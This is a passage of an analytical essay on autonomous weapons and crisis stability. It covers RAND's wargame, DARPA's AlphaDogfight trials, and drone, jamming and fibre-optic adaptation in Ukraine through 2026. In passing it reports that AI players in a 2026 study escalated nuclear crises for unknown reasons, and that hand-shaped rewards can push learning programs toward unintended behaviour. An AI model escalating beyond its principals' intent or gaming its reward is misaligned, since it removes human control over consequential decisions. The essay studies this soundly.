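Altmann and Sauer agreed that the risk of hitting one's own side gives armies a reason to keep people involved, but disagreed about how long armies under pressure would act on it. Horowitz also thought an arms race could begin if officers came to fear their rivals' progress more than they distrusted their own unproven weapons. Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), denied that there was an AI arms race, but thought that believing in one could lead states to test weapons less thoroughly, and that their commanders might then trust weapons they shouldn't.

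Other papers in the same journal issue were also less alarmed than Altmann and Sauer. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used a formal model to study what happens as both sides invest more in a technology. With cyber weapons, more investment helps attackers at first and defenders later, and they thought drone swarms might follow the same pattern. Caitlin Talmadge found that new technology during the Cold War rarely created pressure to escalate by itself, although it could speed up escalation that had other causes. Grauer thought the issue as a whole showed that the direst predictions were unjustified. He also objected that most papers examined one technology at a time, whereas armies will use several together.

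Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nobody can yet measure the effect of AI on nuclear stability, because armed forces have barely begun to use AI in the nuclear domain. He expects people to overrate a new system early on, which encourages automation bias, and perhaps to underrate it later, when it has improved. He also expects states that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI. If he is right about trust, rapid redesign may itself be a problem, because experience with one version of a weapon may be a poor guide to the next.

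### A wargame with "thinking machines"

RAND tried out some of these ideas in a wargame, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). One side played China and the other played the United States and its allies, including Japan, in a future East Asia where all these countries have many autonomous systems. Fukuda described the players' moves in a December 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan.

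The game began with China declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI adviser, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. American and Japanese ships then set their missile defences to full autonomy as a show of resolve and held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. China watched the exercises but did not intervene.

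China next followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move baffled the American players, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleet, causing damage and casualties, and declared victory when the fleet withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

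Fukuda gives two main reasons for the escalation. The Americans could not understand the purpose of the AI-directed blockade, and the Chinese side may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. RAND's summary adds that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the moves Fukuda describes do not clearly show this. The American players had time to puzzle over the blockade, and the steps that led to the first deaths depended on how seriously each side took the loss of a machine.

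RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and more likely when machines decide and people are in danger. The allies mostly used the first arrangement and China the second. But this difference let China choose when to escalate, while the allies could only react. The safer arrangement may therefore put a country at a military disadvantage, which would make it harder for its government to keep.

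We can't conclude much of this with confidence from one game. In the game, China relied more on machines for decisions and also had more people in harm's way, so we can't tell which of these mattered, or whether different players would have fought over the port anyway. RAND called the report exploratory and recommended more games. Heath (2023), in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, warns against studying deterrence and escalation with games built to simulate combat, because military and political questions need very different information.

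Researchers have since tried better designs. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that a research team ran as a randomized trial in early 2023. Players with at least ten years of national security experience received different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI, so the team could compare their decisions. A newer approach replaces the human players with AI models. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis, and say it is still unknown why AI players escalate.

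Burgess Laird, who contributed to the RAND wargame report, applied similar reasoning to Russia in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He warned that if a government slows its attacks to make room for talks, weapons programmed to exploit every opening may respond to the pause by attacking. He also doubted that Russia would try to match American autonomous weapons, partly because it couldn't afford to, and expected it to rely more on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. If so, a new American conventional weapon could raise nuclear risks even if Russia never built a similar one. Laird was making a forecast, though, and the war in Ukraine later gave Russia strong reasons to invest in drones.

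### Learning to dogfight against old copies

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs flew simulated F-16 fighters in close-range duels. The trials were an early example of software finding tactics through repeated simulated combat. Eight teams took part, ranging from a four-person firm to the large defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and each had spent less than a year on its program.

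In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) explain how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and a set of practice opponents. The best one used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a score and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. It trained against a pool of older copies of itself. Once the newest version won often enough, the laboratory added a frozen copy of it to the pool and began training the next version. The program faced stronger copies more often, but also some weaker ones, so that it didn't learn to beat only one kind of opponent.

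This resembles an adaptation cycle, but without a war. Each version is developed in response to the previous one, and the simulation runs much faster than real time, so the program can fight many duels in quick succession. However, the program faces only tactics that earlier versions have found, under rules the simulator's designers chose, while a real enemy can do something that isn't in the simulator.

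The teams differed in how much they relied on human knowledge. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second. The team trained three programs for different parts of a fight and a fourth to switch between them, using rewards that drew on expert knowledge of dogfighting. Such rewards speed up learning, but DeMay and colleagues warn that they can encourage behaviour the designers didn't intend and stop a program from finding the best solution. An engineer at the winner, Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, said in a question-and-answer session that it had used only reinforcement learning (Aviation Today, 2020).

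On 20 August Heron's program beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", by five duels to none. It often attacked head-on with its gun, a difficult move that fighter pilots rarely make, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which had also entered a team. Its simulated aircraft stayed within the physical limits of a real F-16. But Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Air Force training rules tell pilots not to pass within 500 feet of each other, and the program had no such rule. The head-on attack was therefore partly a discovery and partly a result of the simulator, where a collision kills no one. Banger tried to learn from the program's methods and lasted longer in each round, but he never hit it.

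Other conditions favoured the machine. It had exact information about the position and movement of both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. The fights were one against one, with guns only, and Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset, which fighter pilots do not usually train with. Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, spoke of a "limited environment" in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The result showed that a small company could quickly produce a program with superhuman aim and reactions in a narrow task. It gave little evidence of how such a program would perform in an air battle with missiles, jamming and several aircraft on each side.

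### From the simulator to real aircraft

Javorsek estimated in 2020 that even a perfect program would take about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-16, but experimental flights came sooner. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that machine-learning programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, and that it fought a mock duel against a piloted F-16 in September 2023. The US defence secretary had forecast such a contest for 2024, according to slides published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association.

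The team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights. Engineers updated the flight software overnight and flew the new version the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. This is far faster than the roughly eight weeks between upgrades on the Ukrainian front, but the engineers were working beside a single aircraft, without enemy interference.

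Two pilots sat in the X-62A's cockpit for safety while it came within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft at 1,200 miles per hour. The Washington Times (2024) noted that neither the Air Force Research Laboratory nor DARPA said which side had won. The flights show that such programs can control a real fighter safely near another one, with people ready to take over, but not that they outfight pilots outside a simulator.

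Later trials were closer to how modern air forces expect to fight. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let software from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in practice combat beyond visual range, again with a pilot aboard. The US Air Force began flying two types of uncrewed jet meant to accompany its fighters, and in early 2026 it tested them with autonomy software from outside companies. If the same aircraft can run software from several suppliers, an air force can change how the aircraft behaves without waiting years for a new design.

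### Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh

During these experiments, many observers thought two wars showed that autonomous weapons were already in use. The first was in Libya, where the government in Tripoli was fighting the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. In March 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on an attack a year earlier against Haftar's retreating troops. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, among the weapons used and wrote that such systems could attack without a data link to an operator. News reports then described the attack as perhaps the first in which a machine had attacked people without human control.

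The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but it did not document a case in which one selected its own target, or identify anyone killed that way. It also wrote that drones had "remotely engaged" the troops, which could mean that operators were in control. The head of the manufacturer, STM, said the drone needs an operator to approve an attack. Wreckage alone is unlikely to show whether an attack was autonomous or operator-controlled, because the same drone can fly in either mode. Even if some of the attacks were autonomous, there is no sign that autonomy decided the campaign. Turkey had also sent larger remotely controlled drones, air defences and jamming equipment, which did much to turn the war against Haftar.

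A turning point seemed more plausible after Azerbaijan and Armenia fought for 44 days over the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020. Azerbaijan used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, which crews fly by remote control, and Israeli loitering weapons. It also flew old biplanes without pilots over the front to make Armenian air defences reveal their positions. Its drones then destroyed large numbers of vehicles and guns, and videos of the strikes spread around the world. Azerbaijan won back much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s.

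Shaikh and Rumbaugh (2020), in *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, attribute much of this to Armenia's weak air defences. Most of the systems were Soviet designs several decades old, and the TB2 flew too high for many of them to reach. Azerbaijan also needed infantry to win. Its soldiers had to fight through mountains on foot to take the town of Shusha, and Armenia accepted a ceasefire within days of losing it.

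Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, found little support in the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh for the broader claims that drones give attackers the advantage, let weak armies match strong ones and make close combat obsolete. Air forces have always competed to find the enemy without being found, and the drones in these wars were slow aircraft with radio links, which a competent defender could detect, jam or shoot down. They worked well when the side using them could also suppress the enemy's air defences, which takes skill, money and other weapons. The argument is convincing for the larger drones used in these wars, but these wars provide little evidence about huge numbers of cheap single-use drones, which became common only later, in Ukraine.

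Azerbaijan's drones may have influenced its decision to go to war by making a quick victory look more likely. But Azerbaijan also had a long-standing grievance, a richer economy and Turkey's support, so it is hard to say how much difference the drones made. Neither side had nuclear weapons, and Russia, Armenia's ally, did not join the fighting. The war's short length probably mattered a great deal. Armenia had some better air defences and jamming equipment, but only six weeks to work out a response while its army was losing ground. The drones gave Azerbaijan enough of an advantage to win in that time, though a stronger or better-prepared defender might have cancelled it within months.

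## 2022 to 2024: drones, jamming and onboard targeting in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies had years to adapt to each other's drones, compared with the six weeks Armenia had to counter Azerbaijan's. They started with commercial camera drones. By the end of 2024 they had added single-use attack drones, jammers, frequency changes, image recognition and drones controlled through a cable. Most of these changes were responses to the enemy's previous one.

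### Camera drones as spotters for artillery

In the first months of the invasion, small drones mainly found targets for artillery. According to *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, a study by the British defence think tank RUSI based on Ukrainian General Staff data, massed fire from two artillery brigades stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv. Gunners usually can't see their targets, so someone else has to find them and report where the shells land. Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* describes how Ukraine's crowdfunded Army of Drones programme supplied drones for this work down to company level and trained thousands of operators.

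Drones made artillery faster as well as more accurate. The Economist, citing RUSI, reports that Russian units with their own drones could hit a target within three to five minutes of spotting it. Units that had to ask a higher headquarters for a drone took about half an hour.

Jamming was the main defense against drones. Jack Watling of RUSI wrote in The Spectator that Ukraine lost 90 percent of the drones it flew before July 2022, mostly to electronic warfare. On average, a quadcopter, the common four-rotor type, lasted three flights, and a fixed-wing drone lasted six. Some drones that returned had still failed their missions because jamming had disrupted their navigation or sensors. Ukraine coped mainly by flying very large numbers of drones.

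Local results differed widely from these averages, since the unit near Donetsk whose Mavic survived for six months was flying later that same year. Russian jamming became denser as the front settled. In 2023, RUSI's *Meatgrinder* estimated that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front, and that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month.

### Turning the drone into the weapon

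By June 2022 Ukraine was running out of shells, and Russia was firing ten times as much artillery. FPV drones helped fill this gap because they were cheap and could both find a target and crash into it, whereas camera drones needed another weapon to hit what they found. Euromaidan Press (2024) reports that the Ukrainian drone maker Escadrone first hit Russian armour with FPV drones in September 2022, and puts the cost of a drone at about $500.

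The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, dates both armies' first use of FPV drones to late 2022 and considers them to have been indispensable to both by 2023. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) describes Ukraine as the pioneer and Russia as a fast follower that was using FPV drones against Ukraine's counteroffensive by summer 2023. By either account, Ukraine's lead lasted less than a year. Much of the technology was commercial, so Russia could buy the same parts.

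An FPV drone could fly about six times as far as the most advanced anti-tank weapon. But it carried a small explosive charge and needed a skilled pilot, and CNAS found that a hit was more likely to disable a large vehicle than to destroy it. Artillery then destroyed the disabled vehicle. CNAS also warned against judging the drones by the videos both armies posted online, since almost all show successful strikes and nobody knows how many attempts failed.

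CNAS covered the war only up to August 2023. Its view that small drones could not replace artillery now looks dated in one respect, since drones later caused most casualties, largely because of their numbers. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024, according to the Polish think tank OSW (2025).

### Jamming and the contest over frequencies

A radio-controlled drone receives its pilot's commands on a particular frequency. A jammer transmits on the same frequency, and if its signal is strong enough, the drone can't pick out the commands. Watling and Sylvia (2025), in *EW In Land Operations*, compare this to a weak lamp that becomes invisible beside a much brighter one of the same colour. The link is weakest as the drone closes in on a vehicle, when the pilot needs it most, because the drone is then far from the pilot and close to any jammer on the vehicle. It is also flying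 low, so hills and buildings may block the pilot's signal.

The best figures for the effect of jamming come from a different weapon, the American Excalibur artillery shell, which steers by satellite signals. Watling and Sylvia report that 70 percent of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, and most misses happened because troops reported the wrong coordinates. By August 2023, Russian electronic warfare had cut the hit rate to 6 percent, so Ukraine needed almost 12 times as many shells for each hit.

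Drone crews could respond by changing frequency. New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* (2023) describes operators switching frequencies and engineers rushing out software fixes while Russia adapted its jammers. A new frequency works until the enemy notices it and obtains a jammer that covers it. In a case described in The Economist's *Fighting flight*, Ukraine took weeks to understand what was happening and get suitable jammers. Reprogrammable radios can shorten this delay because an army can give them a new jamming task through software.

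Jamming can also disrupt the equipment of the side that uses it, and RUSI found that Russian units made little effort to prevent this. Neither Russia nor Ukraine tried very hard to make its commercial drones resistant to jamming. CNAS explains that protection would have raised the price considerably, so both preferred to buy more cheap drones and accept the losses.

### Why a lost link favours autonomy

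When jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, an army can either lose the drone or let it finish the attack by itself. Armies therefore have a reason to add some autonomy, even if they would rather keep a pilot in control.

A simple calculation shows how strong that reason is. Suppose the link holds to the end on a share q of flights, and the pilot then hits the target with probability h. On the other flights the link fails and onboard software takes over, hitting with probability s. The overall hit rate is:

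q × h + (1 − q) × s

Without onboard targeting software, a drone that loses its link to the pilot misses. As an invented example, suppose the pilot hits the target on 60 percent of flights when the link holds, and the software hits it on 30 percent when the link fails. If jamming is light and the link holds on 90 percent of flights, adding the software raises the overall hit rate from 54 to 57 percent, which may not be worth the money. If jamming is heavy and the link holds on 30 percent of flights, the hit rate more than doubles, from 18 to 39 percent, even though the software is only half as accurate as the pilot.

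The distance from the target at which jamming cuts the link also affects what armies automate. If the link fails in the last few hundred metres, the pilot has already chosen the target and the software only has to steer, so jamming at this range encourages armies to automate steering. If it fails several kilometres earlier, the pilot may not have seen a target yet, and the drone is lost unless it can find one itself. This encourages armies to automate the choice of target, which takes far more away from human control.

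### Machine vision from 2023

Machine-vision guidance holds a drone on a chosen target. Both armies have worked on it since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Russia first used it in the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024.

Ukrainian developers found onboard targeting harder than they had expected. The head of one drone manufacturer said in summer 2024 that the guidance algorithms were too weak, and that Russia had put its jammers along the front line instead of next to likely targets. Crews therefore struggled to stay in contact with their drones after launch, a serious problem when the software can take over only once a pilot has found the target. Another manufacturer said in May 2025, after almost two years of testing, that the technology was still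 "raw". The cameras on FPV drones could not recognize a target from 500 metres, and the software had trouble following moving vehicles. The technology normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

The Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army had used AI drones at scale as of 2 June 2025. It expected developers to need more time, testing and money, and cheap FPV drones to remain necessary in the coming months. Ukraine was short of computing power and AI specialists, while Russia still lacked a shared system for collecting the battlefield data used to train such software.

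There were a few signs of more ambitious designs. In May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist described test groups of two to six Russian drones that reportedly selected targets and attacked without an operator's approval. The institute based its assessment largely on developers' statements and combat footage, and it gives no measured hit rate for machine vision, but its conclusion is consistent with the tiny share of AI-guided drones in Ukraine's 2024 contracts.

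### The Lancet

The Lancet is a loitering weapon made by the Russian company ZALA. Russia has used it mainly against artillery, radars and air defences, often with a separate reconnaissance drone to find the target. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, Ruzic (2026) treats the Lancet as proof that shortages can make an army more effective. Sanctions limited Russia's access to advanced chips and manufacturing, so Russia settled for a fairly simple weapon that cost $30,000 to $35,000. ZALA tested the Lancet in combat and improved it within weeks when operators reported problems with its range, warhead or communications.

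The weapon did damage. Open-source trackers counted about 2,800 strikes up to mid-2024, and Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, wrote in 2023 that it was particularly hard to defend against. Its reported hit rate of 77.7 percent is less certain. Ruzic presents the figure as a Russian claim, and his notes trace it to the tracking site LostArmour and the trade publication Army Recognition. If the count relies on published footage, as open-source counts usually do, it has the problem CNAS described, which is that armies rarely publish their misses.

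The argument about cost depends little on the hit rate. At 77.7 percent, a $35,000 Lancet costs about $45,000 per hit. At 25 percent, it would cost $140,000 per hit, which is still cheap compared with a target worth several million dollars, although a hit may only damage the target.

Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3 drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The following month, Western experts questioned how well the Lancet could recognize objects. Ruzic writes that Russian target-selection algorithms work without meaningful human review, but the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine vision still needed a person to tell targets apart. The institute's account is more convincing for this period because it cites specific failures.

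The Lancet also gives mixed evidence about the effects of constraint. Combat testing and a low price probably helped Russia improve it quickly, but its guidance ran on smuggled Nvidia modules, so Russia evaded the constraint there. Ukraine, with far less money, also improved its drones within weeks, which suggests that direct contact between engineers and soldiers may matter more than sanctions or shortages.

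### Drones on an optical fibre

In early March 2024 Serhii Flesh, a Ukrainian serviceman and radio specialist, published pictures of a captured Russian FPV drone with a spool of optical fibre labelled as almost 11 kilometres long. The fibre replaces the radio link, so there is no signal to jam. The War Zone's *Russia Now Looks To Be Using Wire-Guided Kamikaze Drones In Ukraine* points out that armies have used wire-guided anti-tank missiles for decades.

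Russian sources say one model, the "Prince Vandal of Novgorod", first saw combat later, on 13 August 2024, in Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops had entered that month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024). The drone captured in March may have been part of an earlier trial. The head of the manufacturer said after almost 1,000 uses that the fibre broke in one or two of every ten launches.

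If that claim is right, the link holds on 80 to 90 percent of flights, however strong the jamming. With the invented numbers used above, onboard software would then add only three to six percentage points to the hit rate. Fibre therefore removes most of the military case for letting the drone complete the attack alone. It also gives the pilot a clear picture until impact, so the pilot can still call off the attack in the last seconds, which is impossible once a radio link has failed. Both armies expanded production of fibre-optic drones while machine vision was still unreliable.

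The fibre can snag on trees or buildings, or wrap around the rotors, and it limits how far and how sharply the drone can fly. The War Zone expected fibre to be most useful over open ground on a static front, conditions found along much of the line in Ukraine.

Both armies had invested heavily in vehicle jammers and radio-based drone detectors in 2024, the Kyiv Independent reports, but neither works against the new fibre-optic drones, which do not use radio. Noah Sylvia of RUSI told Euronews (*Ukraine war*, 2024) that the lack of a radio signal also makes the operator harder to locate. The remaining defences were physical, such as cutting the fibre or putting up nets. Both armies had already tried nets against radio-controlled drones.

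Russia used fibre-optic drones heavily in its counterattack in Kursk, where it retook most of the Ukrainian-held area by March 2025. Samuel Bendett, a drone analyst quoted in News Sniffer's *‘They cannot be jammed’*, said these drones went in first to destroy jammers, which cleared the way for ordinary radio-controlled drones. Experts thought the fibre-optic drones contributed to Russia's success, but it is hard to say how much. Russia also had about 70,000 soldiers there, with some 10,000 North Koreans, according to *Ukraine War Tactics In 2024* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025).

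### Do machines make war politically cheaper?

While these changes were under way, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues at Harvard and MIT warned in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that autonomous weapons could make wars more frequent. They argue that the prospect of losing soldiers discourages a country's leaders from attacking, because those deaths would hurt them politically. If machines replace many of those soldiers, fewer families grieve and fewer voters object, so starting a war becomes easier.

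Simmons-Edler and colleagues think a strong state could invade a weak one with little protest at home, and the weaker state, unable to inflict enough losses on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism. Two equally strong states might fight more small clashes, any of which could escalate. The danger would increase as the weapons improved, even if they also killed fewer civilians. They therefore want armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield, but they acknowledge that jamming is one of the conditions that favour removing human control.

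The war in Ukraine looks like a poor fit for this argument. The analysis website Re: Russia puts Russian killed and wounded at about 95,000 in 2022, 250,000 in 2023, 430,000 in 2024 and 415,000 in 2025. The figures come from Ukraine's General Staff and the British Ministry of Defence, which both have reasons to stress Russian losses, but a more than fourfold rise is too large to dismiss. It happened while drones became far more common. Russia replaced its losses by signing up more than 400,000 soldiers in 2024.

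One reason is that drones did not replace soldiers. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* describes them as extending what people can do and complementing artillery, tanks and infantry. Russia still needed infantry to take ground because drones could not do that job, and Ukrainian drones killed those soldiers as they advanced.

This does not refute Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who wrote that autonomous weapons had little military importance in 2024 and might take five to ten years to become central. They were also writing about the decision to start a war, which Russia made before any of these drones were in wide use. Russia's leaders did expect the invasion to be easy. RUSI reports that they planned for a ten-day operation and annexation by August 2022. This expectation made the decision easier, as the argument would predict, but it came from misjudging Ukraine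 and had nothing to do with replacing soldiers.

The war suggests that military deaths do not restrain every government equally. Russia has kept attacking while losing over 1,000 soldiers a day, killed or wounded, so it probably did not need robots to be willing to fight. RAND also found that robots made no significant difference to Russian support for a hypothetical intervention. Fewer deaths might matter more to an elected government considering a war of choice.

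The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that sparing the crew made commanders more willing to take risks within a war. CNAS found that both armies sent drones on missions with a low chance of success because the drones were cheap and had nobody aboard. We can still only guess whether sparing the crew would also make a government more willing to start a war.

### The front line and the risk of war with NATO

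By 2024 the war had become a contest to inflict losses, with little prospect of a breakthrough. Drones made it hard to gather a large force without the enemy seeing and attacking it. *Beyond the drone line* (European Security & Defence, 2025) gives this as a core reason small assaults replaced large ones and the front barely moved after late 2022. A Ukrainian tank commander told Reuters that armoured vehicles could no longer enter an open field (*Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting*, 2026). Russia has advanced an average of 15 to 70 metres a day in its main offensives since early 2024, according to LBC.

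Drones slowed attackers, but so did mines, trenches and artillery. Watling and Reynolds found that Russia's most effective method combined drones, artillery and glide bombs, which aircraft release from a safe distance. Ukrainian soldiers could dig in to protect themselves from drones and shells, but glide bombs could bury them in their trenches. If they moved to avoid the bombs, the drones could find them. Russia kept advancing this way, with heavy losses, but found no way to break through quickly.

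None of these innovations gave either army a lasting advantage. Together they mostly helped the defender, because an attacker has to leave cover and move. This is mildly reassuring for strategic stability. A government that has watched this war has less reason to expect a quick victory over a well-prepared neighbour, and that expectation is one reason a government might attack while it has a temporary lead.

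This sequence of redesigns also did little to increase the pressure on Russia or NATO to strike first. American officials were most worried about Russian nuclear use in autumn 2022, when FPV drones had only just appeared. Their worry came from the speed at which Ukraine was retaking large areas around Kharkiv and Kherson. The slower front that followed may even have made nuclear use less likely, since neither army faced sudden collapse, though other things had changed by then too.

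A war between Russia and NATO might begin very differently. According to a 2026 RUSI report quoted by Forces News, Russian analysts still see the opening period of such a war as decisive, particularly because conventional and nuclear escalation are entangled. RUSI expected Russia to rely then on its more expensive munitions, which are more likely to get through NATO's air defences to vital targets, so cheap front-line drones would matter less in those first days. Long-range drones are more worrying, because Ukraine had already used a few against Russian bomber bases by August 2023.

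## 2025 and 2026: how fast Ukraine and Russia adapt, and what speed wins

By 2025 both armies had cheap drones, jammers, fibre-optic cables and some onboard guidance, so neither could count on being the only one with a type of weapon for long. They differed more in how they found improvements and got them to their troops. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, contrasts Ukraine's system, in which hundreds of firms and volunteer groups work closely with front-line units, with Russia's, in which the state steers the development of new weapons, builds them and scales up production. He thinks the decisive advantage goes to whoever adapts faster. Both armies clearly adapt fast, but it is harder to show how much the faster one gains.

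### How Ukraine organised its cycle

An army normally writes down what it needs, invites bids, and waits while a company develops, tests and builds it. Ukraine kept central purchasing but added a shorter route. Brave1, a government agency, helps more than 2,000 start-ups and small firms find grants and investors and get onto procurement lists, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. In 2025, Brave1 opened an online market where units can order drones, jammers and ground robots directly from the makers.

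Ukrainian units get some of their equipment with points they earn in combat. A crew uploads video of a strike, and officials check it before the unit receives points. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points, and the government raised the reward for killing a soldier from 6 points to 12, which gave crews a reason to concentrate on infantry. Makers also learn which drones work, because units stop ordering those that keep failing.

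Rewards like these favour results that a camera can record, so a crew that spends a week scouting earns less than one that hits a truck. A unit in a quiet sector also earns little, even if it will soon need the equipment badly.

The same videos help train recognition software. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, had stored two million hours of video from drone crews. People mark the vehicles and soldiers in selected frames, developers retrain the software on those frames, and crews load the new version. In *Ukraine’s Drone War*, Kasapoğlu calls this combat data unparalleled and thinks Ukraine's allies could use it to train their own systems. Older footage goes out of date, so the collection is somewhat less valuable than its size suggests.

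Software changes most often. La Grande Conversation (2026), a French online review, reports that weekly updates change how these weapons behave. Many Ukrainian drone operators also modify their own equipment, and their units keep workshops and stocks of parts. Zagorodnyuk describes successful changes spreading through personal contacts and messaging groups, without going through headquarters. Units with good contacts get these improvements quickly, but others may wait weeks for them.

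### Russia's larger production runs

The clearest example of Russia's method is the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia now builds. The Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan made about a hundred a month in 2023 and five to six thousand a month by mid-2026, according to La Grande Conversation. Kasapoğlu reports that Russia launched more than 8,000 Shahed-family drones and decoys in May 2026, a record and about twice as many as in May 2025.

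A standard design is easier to update, because one change on the production line reaches every drone built afterwards. Ukraine has to persuade many separate firms to adopt the same improvement. But Russia tries fewer ideas at once, and a defence that works against one Shahed will probably work against thousands.

Russia has also spread tactics centrally. In 2024 its defence ministry set up Rubikon, a specialist drone organisation. Rubikon hunts Ukrainian supply vehicles and drone pilots, and trains other Russian units in its methods. Killing an experienced pilot can slow Ukraine's adaptation more than destroying a drone, because the pilot takes much longer to replace.

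Ukraine and Russia both mass-produce drones, so the contrast between an inventive Ukraine and a mass-producing Russia is only roughly right. *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle*, a French Senate report (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026), puts Ukraine's output at about 4.5 million drones in 2025 and its use at up to 15,000 a day. Russia's advantage is how quickly it can expand production of a design it has chosen, as it did with fibre-optic drones.

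### Interceptor drones

At first, the problem with the Shahed was the cost of shooting it down. Kasapoğlu puts the price of a Shahed at $20,000 to $30,000, while a Western missile that can intercept it costs about $450,000 to $3.7 million. Even the cheapest of these missiles costs about 18 times as much as a $25,000 Shahed.

Ukraine looked for cheaper defences. One used microphones to detect Shaheds so that crews could shoot them down with heavy machine guns. Russia needed no new weapon to counter this. Janis Kazocins, a former security adviser to Latvia's president, says in The Canadian Press' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026) that the Russians then flew 400 metres higher, out of range of the bullets.

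Interceptor drones can follow a Shahed to that height. They are small and fast, and they destroy the Shahed by ramming it or exploding beside it. At a NATO exercise in Latvia in August 2026, The Canadian Press watched one with a top speed of 350 kilometres per hour destroy a target drone. Many Ukrainian models cost a few thousand dollars. If each interceptor costs $3,000 and a third hit their targets, Ukraine spends about $9,000 for each Shahed it destroys, which is less than Russia spends to build one.

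General Marc Le Bouil, who commands French air defence, told a parliamentary committee that Russia had fitted Shaheds with rear-facing cameras in response to interceptors (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 17*, 2025). An officer quoted in Ruitenberg's *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses* (2026) thought drones were still "a couple of steps ahead" of the defences against them.

Interceptors made the defence affordable, but Russia could still compensate by sending more drones. If Russia launches 4,000 drones in a month and Ukraine stops 90 percent, 400 get through. If Russia doubles the number to 8,000, Ukraine has to stop 95 percent to keep the figure at 400. Russia roughly doubled its launches between May 2025 and May 2026, so Ukraine had to halve the share getting through to keep the number getting through from rising.

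Interceptors also raise fewer worries about human control than most weapons. They usually target drones with nobody aboard, so letting software finish the attack puts fewer people at risk, provided the software can distinguish a Shahed from a crewed aircraft.

### The Starlink restriction

Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service, can carry a drone's video and a pilot's commands far beyond the range of a front-line radio. Ukrainian troops reported a Starlink terminal in a downed Shahed in September 2024. By early 2026 Russia was using Starlink on several types of long-range drone so that pilots could look for targets and change course in flight. Zagorodnyuk writes that this brought live FPV control to ranges once associated only with strategic weapons.

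In February 2026 SpaceX, working with the Ukrainian government, restricted Starlink service in Ukraine to registered terminals. Russian drone pilots lost their connection, as did Russian ground units that had communicated through smuggled terminals. In mid-February Ukraine counterattacked and retook about 200 square kilometres in five days. The Institute for the Study of War thought Ukrainian forces were probably taking advantage of the disruption.

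Russian units fell back on radio relays, cables and Russian satellite services, which were slower or harder to move. The restriction did not stop Russia's long-range attacks, because a Shahed can fly to fixed coordinates without a live connection. The record launches of May 2026 came three months later.

The restriction was unusual because it worked at once across the whole front and Russia could not undo it with a software update. It also depended on a foreign company's cooperation, so Ukraine did not fully control it. Kostiuk and colleagues list dependence on a single satellite provider among Ukraine's weaknesses.

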